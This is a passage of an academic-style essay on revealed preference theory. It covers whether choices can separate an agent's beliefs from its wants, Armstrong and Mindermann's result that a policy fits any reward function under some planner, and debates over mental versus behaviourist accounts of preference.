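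Drèze's method can't reveal what Tess believes about the weather, because she can't influence it. For such events, an observer could ask her to imagine different probabilities. The observer could ask whether, if the chance of a breakdown were known to be one half, she would rather have £30 in a breakdown or £30 otherwise. She would be indifferent on the first account and would choose the £30 in a breakdown on the second. Karni and Mongin (2000), in *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices*, examine two systems for preferences of this kind. Only the one that Karni and David Schmeidler first proposed in 1981 yields a unique belief. The other depends on an arbitrary choice of imagined probabilities.

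But Tess never faces the imagined choice, so the observer has to rely on what she says. Baccelli (2017), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, argues that any complete solution to the problem of state-dependent utility must use preferences that go beyond choices. If so, the sceptics are right that choices alone cannot separate Tess's wants from her beliefs, although an observer who can also ask her questions may still learn what she believes.

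### When bets are good evidence of belief

Tess is a hard case because she has a stake in whether her van breaks down. Köszegi and Rabin (2008) argue in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* that when people have no such stake in an event, their bets on it can reveal both their beliefs and their mistakes.

Suppose a person can bet on either side of a fair coin. If she bets on tails and tails comes up, she has a 45 per cent chance of winning a dollar. If she bets on heads and heads comes up, the chance is 55 per cent. If she chooses tails, and a dollar is worth the same to her however the coin lands, she must think tails has a probability above 0.55, since only then is 0.45 times her probability of tails greater than 0.55 times her probability of heads.

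To find the exact probability, the observer can draw a number r at random between 0 and 1. A bet on tails wins with probability 1 − r if tails comes up, and a bet on heads wins with probability r if heads comes up. Someone who gives tails a probability of p prefers the bet on tails when p(1 − r) > (1 − p)r, which simplifies to p > r. So if the observer asks her at what value of r she would switch bets, her best answer is p.

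Suppose her answer is 0.5 before any tosses, 0.55 after six heads in a row and 0.45 after six tails in a row. She could prefer to win money on tails after a run of heads and on heads after a run of tails. Köszegi and Rabin call such preferences "wacky" and think it much more likely that she is committing the gambler's fallacy by believing that tails is "due" after a run of heads.

An observer who has identified her mistake can learn more about what she wants. Suppose that after six heads she would rather get blueberries on tails and huckleberries on heads than the other way round, and that after six tails she has the opposite preference. If she commits the gambler's fallacy, she is choosing to get blueberries in the case she thinks more likely, so she must like them better. If she has special tastes for particular sequences of tosses, the observer can't tell from her choices which berry she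 prefers in general.

In another example, Fiona and Giles both value money by its square root, but only Fiona commits the gambler's fallacy. After a coin lands heads six times in a row, she prefers a gamble that pays $9 on heads and $11 on tails to one that pays $11 on heads and $9.10 on tails. Giles chooses the second gamble, which pays five cents more on average. An observer who ruled out mistakes would find Fiona's choices erratic, but one who allows for the fallacy can recover her utility function as precisely as Giles's.

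Köszegi and Rabin think the same approach could explain why many small investors trade so often that fees take much of their returns. These investors may enjoy trading, or they may overestimate their ability to pick shares. If they also bet that the shares they buy will do better than others, the second explanation becomes more likely. But Köszegi and Rabin acknowledge that a crash makes money worth more to people who own shares, so their bets on a crash reflect their need for money as well as their beliefs.

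The assumption that a dollar has the same value on heads and tails is about what people want, and it lets the observer work out what they believe. Rawat and Rust report a similar case from a 2025 study of professional tennis players. In it, Anderson and colleagues assume that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing, and they use the directions of the serves to infer how the server thinks each direction affects the chance of winning.

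More often economists reason from beliefs to wants. They assume *rational expectations*, meaning that agents' beliefs match the actual probabilities, and estimate those probabilities from data. The wants they infer depend on this assumption. Values of 10 for the orchard and −10 for the marsh fitted the forager's behaviour if she knew how often the path led to each. If she wrongly thinks that the path always leads to the marsh, the same behaviour means that the marsh is worth 6 to her, and any value for the orchard fits.

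### Mistakes in acting on beliefs and wants

An observer who knows an agent's beliefs can still misread its choices. *A Critique of Hausman's Interpretation of Revealed Preference Theory* (Berneman, 2016) describes an investor who wants the highest return and believes that a soybean fund will beat a mutual fund. She decides to buy the soybean fund but buys the mutual fund instead because of a slip or a sudden emotion. Someone who knew her beliefs but saw only her purchase would conclude that she preferred lower returns.

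With Carl, Bea and the forager, the observer could rely on the softmax rule to account for mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer without such a rule. They describe an agent by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which takes any reward function and returns a policy. The planner includes all the agent's biases, false beliefs and limitations, so Romeo's ignorance would be part of his planner. A planner and a reward function are *compatible* with a policy π if p(R) = π.

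Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner makes the two compatible, in that it returns π when given R. The one-line proof uses a planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives.

This ambiguity is much wider than the one between Carl and Bea. Their rewards could differ only by a shaping term, because the observer knew the planner. When the planner is unknown, every reward function is compatible with the policy.

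### Three explanations that fit any behaviour

Ned drinks coffee every morning and tea every evening. There are two states, morning and evening, and two actions, coffee and tea. Armstrong and Mindermann give three pairs of a planner and a reward function that fit any policy, and the table shows these pairs for Ned's policy.

| Planner | Coffee in the morning | Tea in the morning | Coffee in the evening | Tea in the evening |
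|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Indifferent: coffee in the morning and tea in the evening, whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If Ned's planner is greedy, he wants to do exactly what he does. If it is anti-greedy, he hates what he does and always picks the drink he likes less. If it is indifferent, he wants nothing and acts by reflex.

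A person who knew Ned might say that he prefers tea but makes coffee out of habit when he is half asleep. This explanation also fits, and so does its mirror image, in which all the rewards are reversed and Ned seeks the lowest reward in the evening. In general, if p and R fit a policy, so do −p and −R. The planner −p treats every reward function as if its signs were reversed, so the two reversals cancel out.

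Anyone who wants to help Ned needs to know which explanation is right. A friend making his morning drink should choose coffee if the greedy planner explanation is right and tea if Ned is acting out of habit.

### How badly a helper could do

A cautious friend might look for a policy that is reasonably good whatever Ned wants. In 2017, Tom Everitt and colleagues proved a limit on how well this can work. A policy's *regret* is how much less reward it earns than the best policy would have earned. For any policy the friend adopts, some reward function makes its regret at least half of the largest regret possible under any policy and any reward function.

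Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the friend makes Ned one drink. The largest possible regret is 2, when the drink Ned gets is worth −1 and the other is worth 1. This could happen if the friend always makes coffee. If the friend tosses a coin instead, the average regret is at most 1, half the largest possible regret.

The general result follows from comparing a reward function with its negative. Let R be the reward function with the largest gap, G, between its best and worst policies. If a policy has regret x under R, meaning it falls short of the best policy by x, then it is G − x above the worst. Under −R the worst policy becomes the best, so the same policy has regret G − x. The two regrets add up to G, so at least one of them must be G/2 or more.

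This is a bound on the worst case, however likely or unlikely that case is. A friend who thought it very improbable that Ned hates everything he drinks could reasonably ignore the bound, but would need some way of deciding which explanations are improbable.

### Whether simplicity helps

When several hypotheses fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this rule, known as Occam's razor, fails here. They measure the complexity of a pair by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. They prove only two of the three parts of their argument.

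The first part is that the three explanations in the table are always among the simplest. The shortest program for any pair that fits Ned's behaviour needs only a small addition to calculate his policy, by applying the planner to the reward function. The longer program can then produce the indifferent pair by constructing a planner that always returns this policy and setting all rewards to zero. The greedy and anti-greedy pairs require similar small additions. The shortest program for each of the three pairs is therefore at most a little longer than the shortest program for any pair that fits.

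How much longer depends on the programming language. In a contrived language, the single symbol 0 could stand for the explanation that Ned prefers tea and acts out of habit, while all other explanations took millions of symbols. Switching between two languages changes every complexity by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be arbitrarily large, depending on the languages. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore call a language *c-reasonable* if the conversions never add more than c to the length, and prove their result for such languages. The proof is easy because the definition assumes most of what it needs. Ordinary languages plausibly qualify for a small c, since finding the largest reward takes only a short loop, but there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language.

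The second part compares an explanation with its mirror image, which reverses both the planner and the reward function. The reversal adds little to a program, so in a c-reasonable language the two explanations differ in length by at most c. Simplicity therefore gives the observer little reason to think that Ned likes what he seems to like rather than hates it. More data can't favour either explanation, because both predict it perfectly.

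The third part is Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture that the explanations people find reasonable are considerably more complex than the simplest ones. Without it, Occam's razor might still work. Under a standard simplicity rule, each extra binary digit in a program halves the probability of the hypothesis. Suppose the shortest explanation takes 1,000 digits and c is 20, so the indifferent planner takes at most 1,020. If the shortest explanation is the reasonable one, it could be up to about a million times more probable than the indifferent planner. If the reasonable explanation takes 1,040 digits, the indifferent planner is at least a million times more probable.

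One argument for the conjecture is that human biases are intricate, but this shows only that every explanation of human behaviour is complex, not that the reasonable ones are more complex than the rest. In experiments that Dan Ariely and colleagues published in 2004, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable explanation has to specify the size of such effects in every situation, but so does the indifferent planner, because it has to reproduce the same purchases.

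Their second argument is better. People disagree about which behaviour is irrational, even when they agree about what someone did. In 1984, Joan Miller found that Americans and Indians explained the same actions in systematically different ways. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found in 1974 that people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. To pick out one judge's explanation, a program needs information about the judge as well as the behaviour. But the information about the judge might be short, since choosing between a thousand rival explanations takes only ten bits, which could be less than c.

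Armstrong and Mindermann add that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple rule that separates wants from errors and have not found one. They accept that this is not a proof. The conjecture is plausible but open, and the result about mirror images doesn't depend on it.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. An observer could penalise programs that take a long time to run, but the indifferent planner is as fast as the policy. Limiting only the complexity of the reward function would favour the indifferent planner, whose rewards are all zero, and limiting only the complexity of the planner would favour the greedy one. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three, but would allow mixtures, such as a Ned who is indifferent in the morning and greedy in the evening.

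### Why more environments do not help

Watching Ned in more environments does not rule out the indifferent planner, though a second environment was enough to tell Bea from Carl. Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what Ned would do in every state, and a state can include the environment he is in. Watching him in a hotel, on a ship and in a house without a kettle lengthens the list of states and actions, but the indifferent planner can return the longer list just as easily.

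If a planner and a reward function explain Ned's behaviour in every environment, so do their reversals. Observing Ned in more environments can rule out the greedy planner, but only if the observer assumes that coffee has the same reward everywhere. Under that assumption, the greedy planner doesn't fit if Ned takes coffee in some places and tea in others. No number of environments can show that the assumption is true.

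The theorems about multiple environments assume that the agent follows the best policy, or a known softmax rule, in each one. This fixes the planner, so the observer can learn something about the reward from a change in behaviour. An observer who knows neither the planner nor the reward can always attribute the change to the planner.

### Assumptions that narrow the possibilities

Armstrong and Mindermann think the problem may be solvable. They note that people constantly judge what others want and when they are being irrational, and that these judgements often agree. They infer that people share assumptions about likely wants and reasonable behaviour, and that these assumptions don't come from observing actions alone. They call these *normative assumptions* and hope that a few of them, with enough data, would be sufficient.

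Assuming that agents are rational rules out only one of the three explanations in the table, the anti-greedy Ned, who does as badly as possible. The other two remain, because the greedy Ned gets the highest available reward at every step and the indifferent Ned could not do better, since everything is worth zero to him. The assumption of rationality therefore has to be combined with some restriction on the reward.

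Suppose the observer assumes that Ned's reward depends on the drink and not on the time of day. If Ned is not indifferent between the drinks, he must be making a mistake in either the morning or the evening. He may prefer tea but reach for coffee when he is half asleep, or he may prefer coffee but avoid it in the evening because he wrongly thinks it will keep him awake.

To decide between these, the observer needs to know when mistakes are likely. Köszegi and Rabin suggest looking for circumstances in which people understand their own preferences. If Ned relies less on habit when he is wide awake, the observer can check what he drinks on days when he has been up for hours before breakfast. A switch to tea would support the first explanation. They analyse Fiona in the same way, assuming that a dollar is worth the same to her on heads and tails and that her only error concerns the odds. Armstrong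 and Mindermann would call these normative assumptions, but few people would dispute them.

Agreed assumptions are harder to find in other cases. Köszegi and Rabin describe a pregnant woman who plans to give birth without anaesthetics and then asks for them during labour. She may have underestimated the pain, in which case her later choice serves her better. Or she may have wanted all along to avoid anaesthetics but lacked the self-control, in which case her earlier plan serves her better. The two explanations are equally natural and lead to opposite advice.

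More data could help distinguish these explanations. People who fail to imagine future pain tend to be influenced by how they feel now, so if the woman changed her plan whenever she had a bad headache, that would support the first explanation. A lack of self-control would not obviously have that effect. But the test works only if the observer has already narrowed the possible explanations to these two.

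Computer scientists have also tried to learn biases and preferences together. In 2015, Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman published methods that consider a short list of biases, such as short-sighted planning and hyperbolic discounting, and calculate which combination of bias and preference is most probable. Armstrong and Mindermann describe another method, then under anonymous review, as promising. It starts with a nearly rational planner and adjusts it to fit the behaviour of an agent with systematic biases. The first approach depends on the true planner being on the list, and the second depends on it being close to the starting point.

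More recent work, including Skalse and Abate's on discounting and mistaken models, has mostly studied what follows once an observer has chosen a kind of planner, and does not contradict Armstrong and Mindermann. In their 2026 survey, Rawat and Rust likewise treat recovering preferences and beliefs together as impossible without further restrictions.

### Evidence other than choices

All these results assume that the observer sees only behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann consider what an observer could learn by looking inside the agent. In their example, Alice is playing poker with Bob and holds a full house that only one possible hand can beat. Bob has been betting confidently. Alice calls, matching his bet so that they compare cards. Two exactly opposite rewards could lead her to do this. She may want to win his money and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may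 be attracted to him, want him to win, and have judged from his confidence that he holds the better hand.

If Alice were a computer program, the observer could read her code. One possible program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. Another estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. The observer could tell these two explanations apart by reading the code, but not from her call alone. They would still have to be sure that a variable labelled as the chance of winning represents that chance. With a human Alice, they would have to find out what her brain states represent, which is much harder.

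A simpler approach is to ask people what they believe. In *Stochastic Choice and Noisy Beliefs in Games*, Friedman and Ward (2019) asked people several times how they expected their opponents to play the same game, without giving them results in between. Most people's answers varied, and Friedman and Ward argue that neither learning nor measurement error can explain this. When they analysed beliefs and actions together, variation in beliefs was as important in explaining the data as variation in what people did with a given belief. Many models attribute all of this variation to the choice itself, so the usual analysis of actions would have missed what people's reports added. Because those reports varied, a single one is an unreliable guide to the belief behind a particular choice.

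Even with such evidence, an observer who subtracts mistakes from behaviour assumes that consistent preferences will remain. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* criticises behavioural economists and Hausman for picturing people as having an inner rational agent whose stable preferences are distorted by psychological errors. The paper calls this picture psychologically and philosophically problematic. Ned may like coffee in the morning and tea in the evening without being mistaken at either time, and have no general preference between them for an observer to recover.

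## The case that there is nothing behind the choices to find

No record of Ned's drink choices can show whether he likes what he chooses, hates it or wants nothing at all. Sceptics conclude that an observer can't know which explanation is true. Some economists instead deny that there is any further fact to know, because they regard a utility function as a summary of choices. On their view, two functions that fit every choice an agent could make describe the same fact, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit readings can describe the same temperature.

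### Mindless economics

Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Case for Mindless Economics*, defended this position against colleagues who wanted to bring psychology and neuroscience into their field. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, who oppose them, find three claims in their work:

- Economists should test their theories only against evidence about choices.
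- Two theories that predict the same choices are equivalent in every respect.
- An economic theory should represent choices, ideally as the maximisation of some function.

An economist who accepts the claim about equivalence would see no puzzle about Ned, because they would treat the three explanations as one theory in three notations. Hausman (2011), in *Revealed-Preference Theory*, quotes Gul and Pesendorfer as writing that "utility maximization" and "choice" are synonymous in the standard approach.

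Their main reason is that economics and psychology have different subjects. A critical comment on the paper at the economics website Econlib (2006) grants that results about one subject can't contradict results about another, just as a study of cats can't disprove a theorem about prime numbers. If economists never claimed that shoppers calculate utilities in their heads, a brain scan showing no such calculation doesn't refute them.

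It may seem a remarkable coincidence for someone's choices to fit a utility function if the person has no such ranking in mind. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, reports an evolutionary answer from the game theorist Ken Binmore, which is that agents with inconsistent choices risk exploitation. For example, Ines chooses an apple over a banana, a cherry over an apple, and a banana over a cherry. If she has a banana and will pay a penny for each swap she likes, a trader can sell her an apple, then a cherry, then her own banana back, leaving her three pence poorer. Evolution or experience could therefore produce consistent choices without conscious weighing. But this explains only why consistency needs no conscious ranking, and something in the agent must still produce the choices.

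### Choices, dispositions and the limits of economics

In its boldest form, the slogan that preferences are just choices identifies a preference with what the agent has actually chosen. Hausman (2023), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, objects that he has never had to choose between bran flakes and toast with marmalade. If preferring toast means having taken it when only these two were on offer, he does not prefer toast. If it means never having taken bran flakes when toast was available, he prefers toast to bran flakes and, by the same reasoning, bran flakes to toast.

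A preference could instead be a *disposition* to choose. Salt is soluble even if it never leaves the jar, because it would dissolve in water. Similarly, Ruth prefers apples to bananas if she would take an apple when offered both. Thoma's definition allows for this, since it covers what an agent "does or would choose". Hausman replies that a hypothetical choice is a prediction rather than a choice. To make that prediction, an observer has to assume that Ruth is already disposed to take the apple if she believes she can have either fruit. Hausman argues that in a person, a disposition that depends on belief in this way is already a mental preference.

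The slogan can also express a rule that economists should ignore whatever else a preference may be. Dietrich and List find this rule arbitrary but coherent, and add that it implies nothing about what exists. An economist can follow it without denying that there is something behind the choices. Similarly, archaeologists work from old pots and pans, but their theories are about the people who used them.

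### Summaries and their causes

Thoma defends the behavioural reading while accepting that people have desires. In her example, she drinks coffee one morning because she prefers the taste, and tea the next because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. Her flatmate can explain both choices with these simple desires. An economist who wants one consistent ranking has to include the meeting in the description of the options, and probably also how late she is and whether the milk is running out.

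Thoma doubts that people usually form attitudes to such detailed options before they choose. Someone half asleep may think only of coffee, even though she would have made tea if she had a meeting. Her choices fit a detailed ranking that she has never had in mind. Citing the ranking would not explain much either. If a child swaps one picture card for another and says she preferred the new one, we still don't know whether she wanted it because it is prettier or because it completes a set.

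Thoma thinks that there are wants behind the choices but that the utility function is not one of them. The function summarises a pattern in the choices, from which an observer may be able to infer the wants. She adds that economists can use the same kind of summary for rats and pigeons, which presumably make decisions differently from us.

In *Preferences*, Guala rejects both the behavioural and the mental reading of preferences. He treats them as dispositions that depend on beliefs and can have different causes. In his example, Tony once got food poisoning from a pepperoni pizza and has refused pepperoni pizza three times since. The first time his stomach turned, the second time he remembered the illness and decided not to eat it, and the third time he avoided it out of habit. Guala says Tony has a single preference, produced by three different processes.

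The cause need not be psychological at all. Suppose a buyer compares three cars in pairs and always takes the one that wins on at least two of three counts:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | X | Y | Z |
| Speed | Z | X | Y |
| Price | Y | Z | X |

Suppose a buyer chooses X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. A hiring committee that votes on pairs of candidates by majority will make the same cyclic choices if its three members rank the candidates XYZ, YZX and ZXY. Presenting the options differently might help the buyer, who is using a shortcut to save mental effort. The committee is following its university's rules, and needs a new voting rule to avoid the cycle.

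Guala thinks that preferences are real and help to cause behaviour, but that their causes vary too much for one science to cover. His slogan is "Sociology for committees, engineering for robots, and psychology for humans". Hausman accepts the point and limits his own account, which treats preferences as mental, to humans.

### Preferences as unobservable entities

Dietrich and List compare preferences to electrons. Physicists infer electrons from the trails they leave in a cloud chamber, but don't conclude that an electron is a trail. Their argument for realism has three premises:

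1. The best theories of economic decisions contain relations or functions that play the role of preferences and beliefs.
2. In a normal science, researchers should provisionally accept that whatever their best theories are committed to is real, unless they have independent reasons to doubt those theories.
3. Economics is a normal science.

Economists should therefore provisionally accept that preferences and beliefs are real. A critic might agree that the functions correspond to something real but deny that it is mental. Dietrich and List reply with *functionalism*, the view that a state is mental because of the role it plays. They need only a weaker version, in which playing the role is a sign that a state is mental. Beliefs represent the world to the agent and preferences motivate its actions, so a state that does either is probably mental.

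The conclusion follows from the premises, but critics can doubt the theories on independent grounds. Even Hausman, a realist about preferences, says that nobody has a complete and transitive ranking of all the alternatives. Dietrich and List answer that a physicist's model of a planet is also simplified, and the planet is still real. But astronomers have plenty of evidence for planets that doesn't depend on any particular model, and Thoma doubts that there is comparable evidence for detailed rankings.

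Guala has a different complaint. He asks why so many economists resist the idea of mental states if a mental state is just whatever plays the right role. He thinks they are really arguing about how much psychology their theories should contain, but he agrees with Dietrich and List that something in the agent produces the choices.

Dietrich and List accept that the scale of a utility function matters little, just as it matters little whether a temperature is given in Celsius or Fahrenheit, so they and the behaviourists can agree on that point. The two sides disagree about whether the explanations of Ned's behaviour differ only in scale.

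### Whether preferences cause choices

Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, answers the recent defences, including Thoma's. He disputes the claim that preferences are nothing more than patterns in choices, but he does not object to the methods economists use to calculate utility functions from choices.

Beck first argues that this claim has no special advantage over functionalism. Its defenders like it because it doesn't commit them to any particular psychology, but functionalism doesn't either, since many mechanisms can play the same role. He then uses functionalism to answer Thoma's objection about detailed rankings. Economic theory, rather than everyday talk of desires, can define the role of a preference. The coffee drinker's preference is then the whole mechanism that leads her to choose coffee on quiet days and tea before meetings, even if she is unaware of most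 of it and some of it plays no part on a given morning.

This reading also gives preferences some power to explain. Suppose an observer sees her only on quiet days, when she chooses coffee, and gives coffee a higher utility than tea on every day. The function summarises her past choices perfectly but misdescribes the mechanism behind them, because it rules out the effect of a meeting. This is an argument against equating preferences with actual choices. However, someone who equates preferences with dispositions to choose can also reject the function, because her dispositions include choosing tea before a meeting.

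Beck's next argument is about causes. Economists often explain choices by preferences, but if a preference is a choice, "I ordered the falafel because I preferred it" means "I ordered the falafel because I ordered it". Some philosophers, including Kate Vredenburgh in 2020, have replied that one thing causes another if intervening on the first would change the second. According to expected utility theory, a woman who takes coffee over tea should also take a coin toss for coffee over a coin toss for tea. If she had chosen tea over coffee, she would also have chosen the coin toss for tea, so perhaps one choice can explain the other.

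Beck asks what the intervention would involve. If a prankster guided the agent's hand to the tea and changed nothing else, she would still take the coin toss for coffee. To change both choices, the prankster would have to change whatever in her produces them, and on Beck's account that is her preference. The argument is strong against anyone who equates preferences with choices, but it does not apply to Guala, who already distinguishes preferences from choices and thinks they have causes.

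Finally, Beck considers how Thoma handles mistaken beliefs, such as Romeo's. Thoma describes the options as the agent sees them, including any feature whose perceived presence or absence would change the choice. Beck replies that a feature changes someone's choice because it matters to them, so a list of such features is a list of motives.

### When choices and wants come apart

Rubinstein and Salant argue in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference* (2008) that economists need mental preferences because they want to judge people's well-being as well as describe their behaviour. In one of their examples, a man receives the files of two candidates, A and B, in alphabetical order and chooses A. An observer may conclude that he thinks A is better, but he ignores the contents and always takes the top file.

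Better records of behaviour can solve this problem. If the observer reverses the pile and the man switches to B, his rule becomes clear. Rubinstein and Salant recommend using details such as the order in which a menu or website lists the options, as well as the choice set and the choice.

This solution is hard to apply to another of Rubinstein and Salant's examples. They imagine a man whose choices always minimise his utility, as measured by an "ultimate happiness measure", perhaps because of a mental problem or a bad rule of thumb. A utility function fits his choices perfectly, but it is the reverse of the one that describes his desires. They think it would be absurd to judge his well-being by it. A behaviourist can object that the example assumes a mental utility, but must then say either that this man is no different from a contented man who makes the same choices, or that economics need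 not consider the difference.

Some preferences never show up in choices because no one person controls the outcome. Suppose two friends can't reach each other, and each must go to either the beach or the park. Both would most like to meet at the beach, then to meet at the park, and would least like to miss each other. Each friend's choices can reveal that she would go wherever she expected the other to be, but not that she would rather meet at the beach, since she can't decide where her friend goes. Yet economists rely on this preference when they say that both would be better off meeting at the beach.

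*How mindless is standard economics really?* argues more generally against Gul and Pesendorfer that standard economics has content no general choice procedure can reveal. A defender of hypothetical choices could ask what one friend would do if she could decide for both, but she does not face that choice in the game, so the observer would need some other basis for predicting it.

### Two diners who choose alike

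Priya and Viktor eat at a canteen that serves soup, curry and salad. Priya scores each dish for taste and health and picks the one with the highest total. Viktor picks the available dish ranked highest on a list from his doctor, without considering taste.

| | Soup | Curry | Salad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priya's score for taste | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Priya's score for health | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Priya's total | 8 | 7 | 4 |
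| Place on Viktor's list | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Both diners take soup whenever they can and otherwise choose curry over salad. On Gul and Pesendorfer's view, one utility function describes them both, and utilities of 3 for soup, 2 for curry and 1 for salad describe their choices as well as Priya's totals do. Guala would say that the diners share a disposition that has different causes in each of them. Dietrich and List would insist that there is a fact about who is weighing the dishes and who is following a list. But as functionalists, they could also say that both diners prefer soup, because different processes can play the same role.

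Suppose a researcher times their choices. Priya takes four seconds to decide between soup and curry but only one to decide between soup and salad, while Viktor takes one second over every pair. A realist could take this as evidence that Priya is weighing the dishes and finds soup and curry almost equally good. That inference depends on close decisions being slow, and Priya might hesitate for other reasons. Guala could accept the times as evidence about what causes Priya's disposition. An economist who followed Gul and Pesendorfer's rule about evidence would ignore the times.

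While conditions stay the same, the economist can ignore how long diners take to choose without making worse forecasts. But if the canteen gave them only two seconds, Priya, unlike Viktor, might sometimes take curry by mistake. Knowing their decision times would then have helped the economist forecast their choices.

Knowing the mechanism can help even more. Suppose the cook adds so much salt that Priya lowers the soup's health score to 2. Its total falls to 6, and she switches to curry. Viktor keeps taking soup until his doctor changes the list. A behaviourist can fairly reply that salty soup is a new option, so the two diners never had the same preferences over all possible options. But only someone who knew how they decided could have predicted the difference before either was offered salty soup.

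Beck makes a similar point with an example of Guala's. Neither Tony nor Vince gives money to the neighbourhood Christmas fair. Tony expects nobody else to give and is sorry the fair won't take place, whereas Vince hates Christmas fairs. Tony's regret suggests that he would contribute if he expected others to. A behaviourist could record the difference between them after Tony started giving, but Beck argues that a behaviourist would struggle to explain why Tony's regret was evidence of it beforehand.

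### What would decide between them

Part of the dispute is empirical. If response times, people's reports and knowledge of the mechanisms behind choices regularly improve forecasts of new choices, even economists who care only about choices have a reason to study what produces them. If such evidence rarely helps, these economists lose little by accepting Gul and Pesendorfer's restriction to choice data.

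Psychologists can also test whether people form overall evaluations of their options before choosing. Thoma cites research suggesting that people often construct their preferences on the spot when asked, but she acknowledges that some theories of choice include a stage of overall assessment. If researchers found stable evaluations that existed before the choice and predicted it, a utility function could describe something in the agent's mind. If they found only simple desires, habits and rules, the function would summarise their combined effects. A single theory that explained the preferences of people, hermit crabs and committees would weaken Guala's case against a general mental account, but he thinks such a theory is unlikely.

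These tests could not distinguish Priya from Viktor if they would choose alike in every possible situation. A canteen manager ordering ingredients could treat them as the same, but someone who wanted to know whether they enjoyed their lunch would have to ask them or study how they decide.

If two explanations fit evidence of every kind equally well, Dietrich and List would choose the simpler one. But Armstrong and Mindermann's result about mirror images suggests that simplicity would give little reason to prefer the explanation that Ned likes his drinks to the explanation that he hates them. A realist would then have to say that one explanation is true although nobody could find out which, while a behaviourist would say that the two were always the same explanation.

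## Does the answer depend on how outcomes are described?

An observer has to decide what counts as the same option before testing any axiom, because an agent violates the weak axiom only by reversing its choice between the *same* two options. That decision can determine whether the agent has a utility function at all. When the cook oversalted the soup, a behaviourist could say that Priya and Viktor faced a new option, but few people would have said so if the cook had only switched to another brand of salt.

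### A guest who never takes the largest slice

The best-known example comes from Sen's *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993). A guest, Clara, is offered a plate of cake. She takes the medium slice when the plate holds a small, a medium and a large one, but takes the small slice when it holds only the small and the medium, because she thinks it rude to take the largest. Her choices violate *contraction consistency*, which says that an agent who chooses an option from a set must also choose it from any subset that contains it. Omar broke the same condition when he took the apple from the full bowl but preferred a banana once the cherry had gone.

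Clara looks consistent if we describe each slice by its rank on the plate instead of its size. The table compares her with Hugo, who likes a medium slice best and would rather have too little cake than too much.

| Slices on the plate | Clara, by size | Clara, by rank | Hugo, by size | Hugo, by rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| small, medium | small | second-largest | medium | largest |
| small, large | small | second-largest | small | second-largest |
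| medium, large | medium | second-largest | medium | second-largest |
| small, medium, large | medium | second-largest | medium | second-largest |

If the slices are described by size, Hugo's choices fit utilities of 2 for medium, 1 for small and 0 for large, but no utility function fits Clara's. If they are described by rank, Clara always takes the second-largest slice, while Hugo is inconsistent, sometimes taking the larger of two slices and sometimes the smaller.

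In another of Sen's examples, a man accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea rather than stay at home. If the acquaintance offers him a choice of tea or cocaine, he stays at home. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa described a similar case in 1957. A diner orders salmon when he can have only salmon or steak, but switches to steak when he hears that the restaurant also serves snails and frogs' legs, because the extra dishes suggest to him that the kitchen is good. Both men learn something from an option they don't want, whereas Clara cares about the other slices on the plate because of her manners.

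Sen concluded that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the agent's objectives, values or norms. He called the idea of purely internal consistency "essentially confused".

In *Choosing and Describing*, Neumann (2007) replies that Sen's examples leave out features crucial to the choice. For Neumann, an adequate description includes every feature the agent needs to apply its rule, and under such descriptions the inconsistencies disappear. Neumann denies that this introduces norms into the record, since anyone can check with a ruler that a slice is the second-largest without judging Clara's manners. But the observer still has to know, or guess, that Clara's rule is about rank and Hugo's is about size, so Neumann in effect concedes much of what Sen wanted to show.

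Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, object that redescription saves contraction consistency only trivially. Suppose we describe each option by what Clara takes and what she leaves. "Small, leaving a medium" and "small, leaving a medium and a large" are then different options. The plates of two and three slices have no options in common, so no choices from them could violate the condition. Baccelli and Mongin say the same of the description by rank, but they seem to be mistaken. Clara is consistent under that description too, but a guest can still violate the condition, as Hugo does, because every plate has a largest and a second-largest slice.

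### When every difference counts

Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, gives a recipe for removing any circle of preferences. It works on Ines, who takes an apple over a banana, a banana over a cherry and a cherry over an apple. The observer splits the apple into two outcomes and assigns these utilities:

- an apple when the alternative is a banana: 4
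- a banana: 3
- a cherry: 2
- an apple when the alternative is a cherry: 1

Ines now maximises utility in all three choices.

If the domain includes the whole history up to the moment of choice, an observer can do this for any behaviour whatever. Let h be everything that has happened so far, including the options now on offer, and let π(h) be the act the agent takes after h. Define

U(h, a) = 1 if a = π(h), and U(h, a) = 0 otherwise.

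No act scores more than 1, and the agent scores exactly 1 at every step, so no other policy can have a higher total. The agent therefore maximises U. If the agent sometimes acts at random, the observer gives 1 to every act it might take.

The proof needs a small change if the agent's acts affect how long it keeps acting. A chess program that resigns at move 20 earns 20 points. If it played on instead, it would lose the point for move 20 but could earn more points afterwards. The observer can prevent this by giving 0 points for every act after a departure from π, so that playing on earns only 19.

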